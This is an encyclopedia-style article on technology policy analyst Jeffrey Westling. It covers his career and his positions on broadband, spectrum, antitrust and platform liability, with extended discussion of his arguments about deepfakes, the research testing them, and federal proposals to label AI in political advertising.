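# Jeffrey Westling: career and work on deepfakes and AI policy

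## Education, posts and main policy areas

Jeffrey Westling is an American technology policy analyst with a law degree. He works mainly on telecommunications policy, covering how companies build broadband networks and who may transmit on which radio frequencies. Since November 2025 he has been a senior scholar of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center in Portland, Oregon. A smaller share of his work concerns artificial intelligence. His AI work began with deepfakes (realistic video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen), which he wrote about in 2019. He later covered federal proposals on AI in political advertising and on sexual images published without the subject's consent.

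ICLE (2025) announced Westling's appointment to his current post on 5 November 2025. American Action Forum's *Jeffrey Westling*, a page on his previous employer's site, now lists him as a former director there. Some other sites are out of date, and ITIF's *Jeffrey Westling*, a profile at another Washington think tank, still gives his old title.

### Training and posts

Westling earned a BS in ecology and evolutionary biology from the University of Arizona, then a JD from the University of Colorado Law School. As a law student he was a research assistant at the university's Silicon Flatirons Center, where he worked mostly on wireless questions. ICLE's *Jeffrey Westling* lists four internships from the same years, at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Department of Energy, AT&T's federal regulatory office and the law firm Hogan Lovells. He had therefore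 seen radio policy from inside both the agency that manages the federal government's frequencies and a carrier that buys frequencies to serve its customers before he held a full-time job in the field.

That first job was a legal fellowship at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, telephone and cable services and non-federal radio use. Westling worked in the office of Commissioner Brendan Carr, who later became the agency's chairman. The work included wireless infrastructure and the legal classification of broadband, according to the R Street Institute. Some biographies call the fellowship a clerkship.

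Westling next joined the R Street Institute, by late 2018 at the latest. On 29 November 2018 the institute released a report on state broadband laws with Westling as one of its three authors. ICLE lists his R Street titles as fellow and associate, without dates. He was presumably an associate first, since R Street already called him a fellow when it released the 2019 edition of the report. The byline of his *Should Antitrust Protect Competitors Or Competition?* (October 2020) gives his title as "resident fellow", but a February 2021 press release gives it as "fellow" again, so the change may have meant little.

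Westling apparently became director of technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum (AAF) between October 2021 and May 2022, though the exact date is unclear. Jennifer Huddleston held the post before him. R Street was still presenting his work as its own on 4 October 2021 (R Street Institute, *Two Sides of the Story*, 2021), and by 16 May 2022 he was filing comments for AAF (Westling, *Implementing the Infrastructure Investment And Jobs Act*, 2022). He stayed at AAF until he moved to ICLE in November 2025, and Nick Krosse has since taken over his AAF post.

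Westling also served on the FCC's Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee, an outside group that advises the agency on building networks. ICLE lists this as a past position but doesn't give the years.

### The three employers

All three organizations sit on the free-market side of American politics. R Street raises donations "in support of free markets and limited, effective government". AAF is a Washington nonprofit that dates from 2010 and has 26 employees, according to Built In's *American Action Forum*. Its advertisement for interns, *Technology and Innovation Policy Internship*, says it wants "a smaller, smarter government", which puts it on the center-right. AAF takes no formal positions as an organization, and a footnote to Westling's *Comments on the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund* (2024) states that the views there are the author's alone. The filing names no AAF donors.

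ICLE calls itself nonpartisan and promotes law and economics, the use of economic analysis to judge legal rules. It does not publish a full donor list, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists three gifts from tax filings: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation in 2022, and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also in 2022. The disclosure page of Truth on the Market, a blog where ICLE's scholars write, lists companies and trade associations that have given general support at some time, including Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, SpaceX, Verizon and the National Association of Broadcasters.

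Several of those firms have a direct stake in what Westling writes about, and they want different things from the FCC. Carriers want exclusive licenses, cable companies rely on Wi-Fi, and broadcasters want to keep what they have. ICLE makes roughly this point in a footnote to Westling's *The Invisible Infrastructure* (2026), describing its funding as mostly unrestricted and as coming from firms on both sides of its positions. The footnote does not name the funders, which have included AT&T and Verizon.

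### Broadband

The November 2018 report was the first of three "broadband scorecards". Joe Kane, Westling and Tom Struble graded all 50 states on 44 criteria for how easy their laws made it to build networks. They focused on local delays. Cities and counties control access to public rights of way, construction permits and franchises, and the three writers thought slow or costly approvals held back investment more than anything Congress was doing. The last edition, which the R Street Institute (2021) released on 10 February 2021, covered state laws passed through 2020 and suggested improvements for each state. The grades measure laws, not coverage. A state could score well and still have many households without a decent connection, because sparse population and rough terrain raise the cost of building however easy it is to get a permit.

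The subject also includes subsidies. The FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund pays companies to bring broadband to unserved places. The FCC chose the companies by reverse auction, in which firms compete by asking for less money. Some winners later found that they could not build the networks for the amount they had bid. In February 2024, a group of 69 providers, trade associations, officials and others asked the FCC for an amnesty, a period in which any winner could withdraw with little or no penalty.

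Westling opposed general relief from the penalties for defaulting. He argued that firms released from one program would apply to the next, the much larger Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, and drain money from places with no provider. Regulators who forgave these defaults would also face the same request again in a few years. He added that the penalties could encourage firms to build. Where building has become slightly unprofitable, a firm that owes $3,000 per census block for defaulting may still find it cheaper to build, and residents would get service years sooner than through a new round of grants. Finally, he noted that the auction opened on 29 October 2020, months into the pandemic, when bidders knew that costs would rise. This is his weakest argument, since bidders could know that costs would rise without knowing by how much. He allowed for that uncertainty by accepting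 relief case by case.

FCC staff reached the same conclusion. On 3 July 2024 they rejected the blanket amnesty, finding "no demonstrated need for widespread relief", and promised to consider firms' individual circumstances, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Guidance on Federal Broadband Funding Defaults, Rejects Amnesty Proposal* (2024). It is unknown whether Westling's filing influenced the decision.

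He has also consistently opposed heavier regulation of broadband companies. Westling and Levine (2024) urged the FCC not to reclassify internet access as a utility-style "Title II" service, arguing that this would reduce investment.

### Spectrum

Spectrum means the radio frequencies that governments assign to mobile networks, broadcasters, Wi-Fi and other users. People often call it a scarce natural resource. Westling has objected to the phrase since 2017, when he and Jean Pierre De Vries wrote a paper against it. Using a frequency does not use it up, but channel capacity is scarce, and so is the ability of several radios to work in the same place without interfering with each other.

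Shannon's law gives the first limit exactly: C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the most data a channel can carry per second, B is its width in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Doubling the width doubles the capacity if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, while doubling the signal's power adds at most one bit per second for each hertz. This is why there is a fight over wide blocks of frequencies, since raising transmitter power is an inefficient substitute for them.

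Two agencies manage radio spectrum in the United States. The FCC handles private and other non-federal users, NTIA handles federal ones, and neither can overrule the other. In *Rivalrous Regulators*, Westling (2021) traced the friction between them to their origins. The FCC has to serve the public interest, and since 1993 it has mostly done so by auctioning licenses to whoever values them most. NTIA's role grew out of a committee of federal agencies that wanted to avoid interfering with each other, so it tends to protect existing users. Federal agencies also pay little or nothing for their frequencies, which gives them little reason to give any up.

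Westling examined three spectrum disputes. In the 3.1–3.55 GHz band, which military radar uses, commercial users got only the top 100 megahertz, and in Westling's view they would have got nothing without an act of Congress. Days before an auction of the 24 GHz band, the federal weather agency objected over interference with forecasting instruments in a neighboring band, and it appealed to Congress and the public. At 5.9 GHz, the FCC had set aside 75 megahertz in 1999 for communication between cars. Two decades later hardly anyone used it, and the FCC gave 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses. The Department of Transportation, which held no rights in the band, lobbied to undo the decision.

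Westling conceded that the military may be unable to spare more of its spectrum band, but complained that outsiders cannot find out whether that is so. His proposed remedies ranged from a new cooperation agreement and more engineers to letting agencies sell or lease their spectrum rights, charging them fees for the spectrum they hold, or merging the two regulators' functions. The fees would cost agencies little on balance because Congress would have to give them extra money to pay, a problem only partly acknowledged in the study.

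The first and mildest remedy was a new agreement that the FCC and NTIA signed in August 2022, replacing one from 2003, with regular meetings and earlier notice of plans. It did not solve the harder problem, and *The Invisible Infrastructure*, a brief Westling published with ICLE on 24 July 2026, returns to all three disputes. A 2025 law requires the government to find 800 megahertz for auction, at least 500 of it from federal users, but setting a target does not by itself clear radars from those frequencies. If the Defense Department refuses, Westling expects the FCC to turn to frequencies it controls, including the 6 GHz band that newer Wi-Fi depends on.

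The brief's newer idea is a change in how regulators judge interference. They have usually assumed that every transmitter is running at full power, in the worst spot and the worst conditions, all at once. Westling would have them list the hazards, decide how to measure the harm from each, estimate how likely and how severe each one is under realistic conditions, and combine the results into one overall assessment of risk. The FCC did something like this when it opened the 6 GHz band, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Westling says aircraft and weapons systems, where one rare failure could kill people, would keep strict protection because severity counts alongside likelihood. That is reasonable, but the probability of a rare event is also the hardest number in the calculation to estimate, and incumbents and newcomers will each bring their own estimates. He wants agencies to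 publish their models so that outsiders can test them.

In the brief, AI both adds traffic, in bursts and with more uploading than phone networks are designed for, and helps manage the airwaves, for instance by running thousands of simulations on a virtual copy of a real radio environment. Westling and Stout (2026) made the same case more briefly in *The AI Boom Still Runs on Old-Fashioned Airwaves*, published the day before a Senate hearing on AI and networks. The argument about demand relies more on a description of AI traffic than on a forecast of its volume. Much of the rest, especially the diagnosis of two agencies with clashing incentives, was already in the 2021 study. Westling held these views four years before ICLE employed him, which counts against the simplest suspicion about funding, that it led him to adopt them.

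Westling also urged the FCC to act quickly on the upper C-band, in a statement that ICLE (2026) published on 30 June 2026. The FCC planned to auction 160 megahertz of the band for mobile networks, and it adopted the order on 22 July. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) called the adoption a "significant milestone". The FCC needed little persuading, because Congress had already ordered an auction of at least 100 megahertz of the band by July 2027.

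### Antitrust

In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google, and the House Judiciary Committee published a report on the power of online platforms. Writing on the technology site Techdirt, Westling responded to the report by citing a familiar principle from American case law, that antitrust protects competition, not competitors.

His example was the box at the top of Google's results that answers a question directly. The committee complained that the box drew traffic away from specialized search engines, and it wanted to relax the rule that a plaintiff in an attempted-monopolization case must show a dangerous probability that the firm will succeed. Westling thought rivals were losing to a product that users liked. He wrote that other firms could still beat Google with something better as long as it could not monopolize the specialized market. If Google did break the law, he argued,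 the Justice Department's lawsuit showed that existing law could be used against it.

The disagreement is about when the law should intervene. Someone who thinks a dominant search engine can severely weaken its rivals long before it monopolizes their market will want earlier legal intervention, and Westling offers no evidence on how often this happens. He writes that, "as far as we can tell," Google had not monopolized these services.

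Westling's telecommunications work reflects the same outlook. In May 2026, Westling, Fruits and colleagues advised the FCC on the state of competition in communications in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. ICLE argues in *FCC Should Modernize Communications Policy for Converged Markets* that networks are expensive and that a policy of maximizing the number of competitors could undermine the investment that pays for them. It wanted merger reviews to consider only actual effects on competition.

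### Platform liability

Section 230, a US provision of 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. Before it existed, a platform was liable only for unlawful material it knew about, so companies that feared lawsuits had a reason not to look for it. Section 230 removed this problem, which lawyers call the moderator's dilemma.

In March 2020 a bipartisan group of senators proposed the EARN IT Act, aimed at child sexual abuse material. A commission under the attorney general would draw up best practices, and platforms that did not follow them would lose Section 230's protection in this area. Most critics feared that the commission could treat end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, as bad practice. Westling shared that fear in a Techdirt article on 9 April 2020, but thought a less noticed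 clause was more harmful.

Under existing federal law, a platform commits a crime only if it actually knows that the material is on its service. It must remove and report what people point out to it. The bill would have replaced the knowledge requirement with recklessness, which the Model Penal Code, a widely used template for criminal statutes, defines as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". It would also have let private plaintiffs sue, and state prosecutors charge, platforms that ignored the best practices. Together, these changes would mean that a plaintiff no longer had to prove that the company knew about an image, and thin moderation could itself be the evidence. It is unclear whether a company would be reckless if it found illegal material from one internet address and did not check everything else from that address, or whether the answer would change if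 the address belonged to a public library with hundreds of users a day.

A company cannot know in advance how a court will rule, so it removes anything that might be a problem, including lawful posts. Westling expected the effect to vary with company size. The largest firms would move moderators to this material from terrorist recruitment or hate speech. Mid-sized firms might remove anything that showed a child. Small firms might stop accepting unvetted posts.

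His evidence is an analogy with copyright, where internet providers get legal protection if they "reasonably implement" a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Courts have refused that protection to a provider that cut off too few, and Westling infers that providers will now act on more complaints. The inference is fair, but he gives no count of customers wrongly cut off, so the size of the effect is a guess. One could also object that recklessness requires a company to have been aware of the risk and ignored it, so a small forum that never suspected anything might well win its case. It would still have to pay to defend itself, though, and Westling's argument depends more on those legal costs than on who wins.

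Platforms could have avoided most of this by following the best practices, but nobody had written them yet. The new dilemma would have been small if the practices were mild, but if they ruled out end-to-end encryption, platforms would have faced the choice Westling described, between protecting users' privacy and going to court. He added that there were better ways to fight such material without giving up encryption, but did not name one.

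## How deepfakes entered the work at R Street, 2018 to 2020

Westling started writing about deepfakes in October 2018, with an opinion article for the news site Morning Consult, which the R Street Institute also carries on its own site. *Can BuzzFeed Save Us From Deep Fakes?* opens with a hoax that involved no video. A Facebook user who claimed to be a competitive barefoot runner had complained about acorns "littered" on the sidewalk. The post went viral, and several news outlets reported the outrage without checking the story. BuzzFeed called the user and found that the post was a joke. Westling thought deepfakes would create a similar demand for fact-checkers, and that a law written too early might stop such services from appearing.

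He developed the argument over the following year. He published two essays on Techdirt in January and February 2019, and a short brief in March with Charles Duan, R Street's director of technology and innovation policy. In June he filed a statement for the record (written testimony, not an appearance at the hearing) with the House Intelligence Committee. In September he presented a paper at TPRC, a research conference on communications and information policy. The pieces overlap considerably, and the June statement is the fullest version.

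### The Photoshop precedent

In *Deep Fakes: Let's Not Go Off The Deep End*, published on Techdirt on 30 January 2019, Westling argued that people had learned about Photoshop from its misuse. He said this was why a warning Newsweek made in 1990 had not come true. Adobe released Photoshop that year, allowing anyone with a Macintosh to alter photographs, and Newsweek warned that governments with something to hide would no longer have to worry about photographers.

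In June 1994 Time darkened O.J. Simpson's mugshot for its cover, while Newsweek ran the picture unaltered, and supermarkets displayed the two magazines together. Health organizations warned that retouched cover models encouraged eating disorders. Botched edits, with an extra hand or a misplaced object, became a running joke. News organizations adopted ethics codes for photographs, and in 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired a photographer who had combined two pictures from Iraq into one. These responses developed without major legislation.

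Westling expected deepfakes to go the same way. In his June statement, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* (2019), he told the committee that many deepfakes had mistakes anyone could see, and that scandals were already educating the public. Three weeks earlier, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk, had spread to millions of people on Facebook. The Washington Post exposed the manipulation, and the cable networks covered the story at length.

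The Photoshop analogy is weakest on who did the adapting. Ethics codes and dismissals worked because the people altering photographs had editors, whereas a stranger who posts a deepfake has none. Westling saw some of this, and wrote that anyone with a smartphone could now make a fake, that news traveled faster than in the 1990s, and that debunking might work less well as fewer people relied on traditional news. In the 2018 article he also called it unlikely that the same chain of events would solve the problem again, a concession that is hard to find in the later pieces. He also quoted Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of The New York Times Magazine, who thinks that trust in photographs did erode. If Ritchin is right, Photoshop is a less comforting precedent, because society lost some of its trust in photographs and learned to live with that.

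### Trust, prior belief and simple fakes

In the second essay, from 28 February 2019, Westling argued that whether people believe a deepfake depends less on how real it looks than on who shares it and what they already think. He was challenging an assumption behind much of the alarm about deepfakes, that people would believe them because they looked real. He cited research in which people were more likely to trust an article when someone they trusted had shared it. He explained this by evolution, saying that groups whose members could rely on each other did better, so humans are inclined to believe their own circle. This explanation is speculative, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

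Westling's example of prior belief was the crowd at Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration. Many supporters insisted that a photograph showed a fuller National Mall than it did, despite a side-by-side comparison. This shows that a genuine image can fail to convince people who don't want to believe it, but Westling's next step required evidence that a crude fake convinces people as well as a good one.

Westling argued that simpler fakes, such as an edited photograph or a false story, can exploit the same loyalties and prejudices as deepfakes, and that memes spread quickly because they are simple. Some disinformation specialists agreed. In Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019), Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studied Russian campaigns, predicted that deepfakes would be "less of a problem than funny memes." Linvill noted that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian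 manipulation operation, had barely used outright fake news after early 2015.

Westling's most specific evidence was a psychology experiment in which, he told the committee, "almost 30 percent" of subjects partially or fully remembered an event that never happened after researchers merely described it to them. According to Loftus (1997), in *Creating False Memories*, each of the 24 participants received a booklet with four short stories from their childhood, three true and one a false account of getting lost in a shopping mall at around age five. After reading it, seven (29 percent) said they remembered at least part of the false event, and six still did in two later interviews.

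The sample was so small that one person more or less changes the result by four percentage points. A bigger problem with Westling's use of the experiment is that nobody in it watched a fake video, so it can't show that text works as well as video. It does fit his point about trusted sources quite well, because the participants thought that a close relative had recalled the event.

The finding has since become doubtful. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment with 123 people and classified 35 percent as having a false memory, but only 14 percent said they remembered the event when asked directly. The psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then went through the transcripts. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they report that half of the people counted as having a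 false memory were describing a real experience of getting lost or something similar. They accept five of the 43 false memories originally counted, or about 4 percent of the sample. Westling could not have known this in 2019, but the number is no longer a good reason to think that human memory is so easy to fool.

Westling returned to the subject of trust in April 2020, after the mathematician John Horton Conway died of COVID-19. The news first appeared in an unsourced tweet by another mathematician. Most readers believed it at once. Then some noticed the missing source and suspected a hoax, people deleted their condolences, and editors fought over Conway's Wikipedia page. Westling took this as a lesson in checking before sharing. But the news was true, so it is also a small example of sensible caution leading people to doubt something real.

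### Public education instead of platform liability

Westling accepted that deepfakes would do harm while the public adjusted, so he wanted Congress to shorten the adjustment, mainly through education. His model for this was a video BuzzFeed released in April 2018, in which Barack Obama appears to deliver a public service announcement until the viewer learns that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. Westling didn't think education would be enough to stop disinformation, and he thought it would help only people who want the truth more than they want confirmation of their views.

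He also urged Congress not to use deepfakes as a reason to regulate platforms more widely. In the March brief (R Street Institute, 2019), Westling and Duan wrote that any measure should target the person who makes and shares a harmful fake, not the technology. They opposed changing Section 230, partly because they expected platforms to respond by removing lawful posts. Westling later predicted the same effect from the EARN IT Act.

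The brief also relied on companies and researchers to detect fakes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working with academics who looked for signs such as unnatural blinking. Westling and Duan expected deepfake makers to get around each method and the detectors to adapt. That may well happen, but the detectors could still be behind when a damaging fake appears.

### Chesney and Citron's objections

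The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron made the opposing case in *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security* (2019). Like Westling, they reject a general ban and think that people believe what suits them and pass on what their friends share. But they argue that these habits make a realistic fake dangerous. They cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter in which falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than accurate news.

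Timing is central to their argument. A fake released on the eve of an election only has to be believed for a few hours, and debunking it the next week can't undo the vote. The process Westling described with Photoshop took years, so a society can adapt well in the long run and still be vulnerable just before an election.

Their best-known objection concerns what they call the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain because they can dismiss real evidence as fake once people know fakes exist. They write that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes." This is a problem for Westling, whose main proposal was to educate the public.

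Westling responded to the problem he had mentioned in January in his conference paper, *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* According to its abstract, critics assumed that people would either believe every deepfake or stop believing video altogether. Westling expected something in between, with society developing "proxy mechanisms" for judging whether a video is reliable. He reasoned that trust in images may come largely from social norms about how people use them, and that norms can change. The abstract doesn't specify these mechanisms, but judging by his earlier pieces, they may include the publisher's reputation, professional codes and fact-checkers. In a comment quoted in R Street Institute's *How to counter deepfakery in the eye of the digital deceiver*, he argued that people have never judged what is true by the content alone.

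This is a reasonable answer for video that comes through a newspaper or a broadcaster. It is less convincing for a bystander's phone recording of, say, a police beating. The person who filmed it has no reputation for viewers to rely on, and the people it incriminates have a strong motive to call it fake.

The two sides also disagreed about platforms. Chesney and Citron would give a platform Section 230's protection only if it took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses of its service. They acknowledged that platforms might remove too much content, and suggested an expiry date for the change, caps on damages and a requirement to notify the platform before suing. Westling and Duan's two-page brief doesn't discuss such safeguards.

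In *All's Clear for Deepfakes* (May 2020), Chesney, Citron and Farid answered two other skeptics and drew a different lesson from the Pelosi video. If a crude and quickly exposed fake could do so well, they argued, a more believable one should do more damage. That follows only if realism adds to the effect of viewers' loyalty and prejudice, which Westling disputed. Their stronger point was that most deepfakes then online were sexual videos of women, a harm that public awareness does much less to prevent.

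### The doctored image of Emma González

Both sides cite the same fake picture from 2018. Emma González survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that February and became a prominent campaigner for gun control. Someone took a real picture of González tearing up a shooting target and replaced the target with the US Constitution. The altered picture went viral.

In a footnote to the June statement, Westling counted 5,000 likes and shares for the fake before it was exposed, compared with more than 350,000 for a single tweet exposing it. Chesney and Citron open their article with the same episode and stress that many people believed the fake anyway. In their view, it distorted the debate on gun control, likely caused González anguish, and left other Parkland victims feeling maligned. They think the damage could have been worse, but the original was easy to find, journalists were already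 paying attention to the Parkland students, and the fakes were poor.

Westling's comparison is uneven because the first count stops when the debunking starts, while the second continues. A popular correction also may not reach the people who need it. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which those who had read fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it. But they give no number for the "many" who were fooled, and the harms they list are mostly inferred. Their explanation of why the damage stayed limited is more useful, because it suggests that Westling's mechanism would fail when a fake is well made, its subject is obscure, and there is no original to compare it to.

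The picture, which appeared 28 years after Photoshop's release, was also an ordinary photo edit. Adaptation had not stopped people from falling for such edits, and Westling never said it had. The dispute is over how much deception can remain for adaptation to count as a success.

### Experiments on credibility

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) later tested whether video deceives people more than text or audio does. They hired a professional actor and worked with industry partners to make new deepfakes of political scandals, then compared them with the same kind of misinformation in text and audio. They found that the deepfakes were about as credible as the text and audio. This is good evidence for Westling's claim that simple fakes work as well, and much better evidence than the false-memory study. The problem may still be large,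 since more than 40 percent of a representative sample believed the invented scandals, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) distinguish believing that something happened from changing one's mind because of it, two things Westling tended to treat as one. Video has an advantage in the first, as Hendrix (2021) explains in *Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive*, but only a small one in the second. Realism therefore has some effect, but whether that matters depends on the fake. If it shows a candidate taking a bribe, its maker may only want people to believe that the event took place.

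The same research gives some support to Chesney and Citron. In a second task, Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Westling would have predicted that party loyalty would matter, but here it helps guilty politicians escape blame. Telling people about deepfakes, or prompting them to think about accuracy, only sometimes reduced the effects of the fakes, and then only somewhat, which is a poor result for a policy built on education.

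Another experiment used the BuzzFeed video that Westling had recommended to Congress. Researchers showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom one of three versions, some of which omitted the ending that reveals the trick. The deceptive versions left many viewers unsure what to believe but did not mislead them outright, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, the researchers conclude that the main danger is a general distrust of news on social media. The video may therefore be good education only for people who watch to the end.

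The evidence on the liar's dividend is mixed. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found across several studies that politicians can gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. This worked less well against video than against written reports. Chesney and Citron were therefore right that such lies benefit the liar, but as of 2024 video was still harder to deny than text. That is closer to the middle outcome Westling had predicted, though better fakes could change it.

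### Whether people can spot current AI video

Westling's claim that many deepfakes had obvious flaws described the technology of 2019 and no longer holds. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. The viewers were right 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were right only 43 percent of the time about clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from written descriptions, and they mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

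A larger study, *Sure Enough to Share?*, had a similar overall result. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults on everyday scenes, with AI clips from Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5 percent. Video generators have improved since, so accuracy is presumably lower for the newest ones.

People did better in *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 participants identified 75.3 percent of clips correctly. The set included videos with an obviously altered style, which were easier to catch than small changes to part of a real video. The participants also beat every automated detector in the comparison, which counts against the hope expressed in the March brief that software would keep up.

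None of this refutes what Westling said about trust and context, which never depended on visible flaws. In the two studies with silent clips, participants had to judge from the picture alone. They didn't know who had posted it or whether a news organization had confirmed it, and those are the cues he expected people to fall back on. If viewers can no longer rely on their eyes, these cues matter more, and his argument now has to depend on them almost entirely.

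The March brief recommended teaching people about deepfakes "and how to recognize them," but the second half of that advice has held up poorly. Xue and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident about spotting AI video, and that people who were too sure of their individual judgments were more willing to share the clips. These correlations don't show that lessons in spotting fakes would backfire, but they do suggest that feeling well informed about AI is a poor guide to whether someone can tell what is real.

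## Federal rules for AI-generated media, 2023 to 2026

Westling's 2019 conference paper gained new readers in 2023, when generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) had made election deepfakes a subject for Congress. Jennifer Huddleston, Westling's predecessor at AAF, had by then moved to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Huddleston's statement for a Senate forum on AI and elections that November (*Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, 2023) quoted the paper's prediction that if faked video became common, "society will shift back towards looking at the context behind the video." Huddleston quoted the same passage in another statement to the Senate.

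The passage is a little more specific than the paper's abstract about what viewers would rely on, referring to institutions that investigate a claim beyond what appears on screen, presumably news organizations. Huddleston used it to argue against requiring a warning on all election material made with AI. Campaigns also use AI to translate an advertisement, add captions or clean up a shot, so a broad rule would put the same warning on honest and dishonest work, and viewers would stop noticing it. Huddleston preferred to let companies write their own rules, and noted that Google had decided to require disclosure of AI in political advertising.

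The two statements show that free-market analysts were using the paper, which is some way short of showing that it influenced the Senate.

### The FCC's proposal on political advertising

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a rule that would have required disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements but would not have banned any advertisement. Stations would have had to ask each political advertiser whether an advertisement contained such content. If it did, the station would have had to announce on air that the message contained information "generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence" and record this in the political file it already keeps for public inspection. Cable operators and satellite services would have had similar duties.

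Westling responded in September with *Comments on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (Westling, 2024). His colleague Joshua Levine also covered AI policy at AAF, but Westling was familiar with the FCC. He began with his argument from trust and concluded from it that campaigns don't need AI to deceive people. His new example was an AI-generated image, shared by Donald Trump, in which Taylor Swift seemed to support Trump's campaign. Westling thought most people knew the image was fake, and that it backfired because the news became Trump's use of inauthentic pictures. He gave no evidence that most people knew. Swift is also unusually well placed to expose a fake, so the example is weak evidence of how one would affect a candidate for county office.

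His second argument was that labeling AI content only on television could make fakes online more convincing than if there were no labels anywhere. Suppose a campaign uses AI to make an advertisement in which its opponent appears to promise a tax rise, and runs it both on a local station and before YouTube videos. The station asks whether the advertisement uses AI, the campaign says yes, and the station airs the announcement. The rule doesn't require an announcement on YouTube, because the FCC has no authority over campaign advertising there. A viewer who has watched labeled advertisements on television for weeks may have learned to expect a warning on AI content, and may therefore take the unlabeled YouTube version to be authentic.

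YouTube was a poor example, though, because Google owns it and had by then required disclosures in political advertising for about a year. *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, a filing by the consumer rights group Public Citizen, also describes a YouTube rule that creators must disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. If the campaign obeyed these rules, the viewer would get a disclosure in both places. Westling mentioned neither rule and cited no research showing that viewers draw the inference he feared.

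The argument is stronger for ordinary posts, and the Swift image started as one. Platform policies help less with such posts. X had a policy against deceptive altered media, but Public Citizen says that Elon Musk, X's owner, broke it in July 2024 by posting a deepfake of Kamala Harris.

Westling's third point was that stations would have to question advertisers, store the answers and perhaps pay penalties for false ones, while online companies competing for the same advertisers would not. He also argued that labels could make television advertisements less valuable, and that campaigns would then move more money online. He wanted clear definitions and no significant penalty for a station that didn't know an advertisement contained AI content. He put no figure on the burden. He wrote that both presidential campaigns had spent more on digital advertising than on television by May 2024, but the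 title of the release he cited describes the two as "nearly even", and he wrote elsewhere that political advertisers still preferred television.

Even so, Westling wrote that disclosure requirements "could have positive effects for Americans." He argued that the FCC, if it had the authority, should impose them only together with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance.

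### The case for labels

Public Citizen expected the costs to be small, since the rule required only a single question, a file entry and a prewritten announcement. It argued that a deepfake is fundamentally different from a false statement because it looks like direct evidence, and the person shown has to persuade viewers not to believe what they see. The experiment by Barari and colleagues counts against that claim, because it found deepfakes about as credible as text and audio.

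Public Citizen also noted that in *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint about broadcast-only rules and upheld a disclaimer requirement that didn't cover other media. This supports the view that the FCC's rule could be constitutional, but it doesn't address Westling's question of whether the rule would confuse people.

Public Citizen made a more practical argument, which Westling's filing doesn't address. It said the federal law that forbids stations to censor candidates' advertisements was blocking state rules on AI in broadcasting and discouraging stations from requiring a label even when they knew an advertisement was deceptive. It wanted the FCC to declare that labels are not censorship. If Public Citizen is right about the law, this is a difficulty for anyone who expects norms to develop without government action, because an existing federal rule was hindering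 one such norm.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group, supported the proposal but shared the worry about confusion. Fergusson (2024), in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, objected that the same vague sentence would cover both an AI-generated jingle and a fabricated speech by a candidate. A campaign could put an obviously artificial background behind a subtle fake of its opponent, and viewers might assume the label referred to the background. EPIC proposed a more specific label, such as one stating that AI had generated a depiction of a candidate. This would also address much of Huddleston's objection to warnings that cover everything.

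The proposal stalled, and the FCC did not adopt it before the November 2024 election. Brendan Carr, Westling's former boss, had voted against proposing it and became FCC chairman in January 2025. In September 2024, the FEC had declined to write its own AI rule, so the joint approach Westling preferred did not happen either.

### Evidence from the 2024 campaign

Westling's evidence that people were exaggerating the danger came from Meta. In its report on covert influence campaigns for the second quarter of 2024, the company found that generative AI had given their operators only incremental gains. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, had said earlier that year that people had made little systematic use of the tools to disrupt elections. Meta can see much of this activity, but it has an interest in reporting that its platforms are under control.

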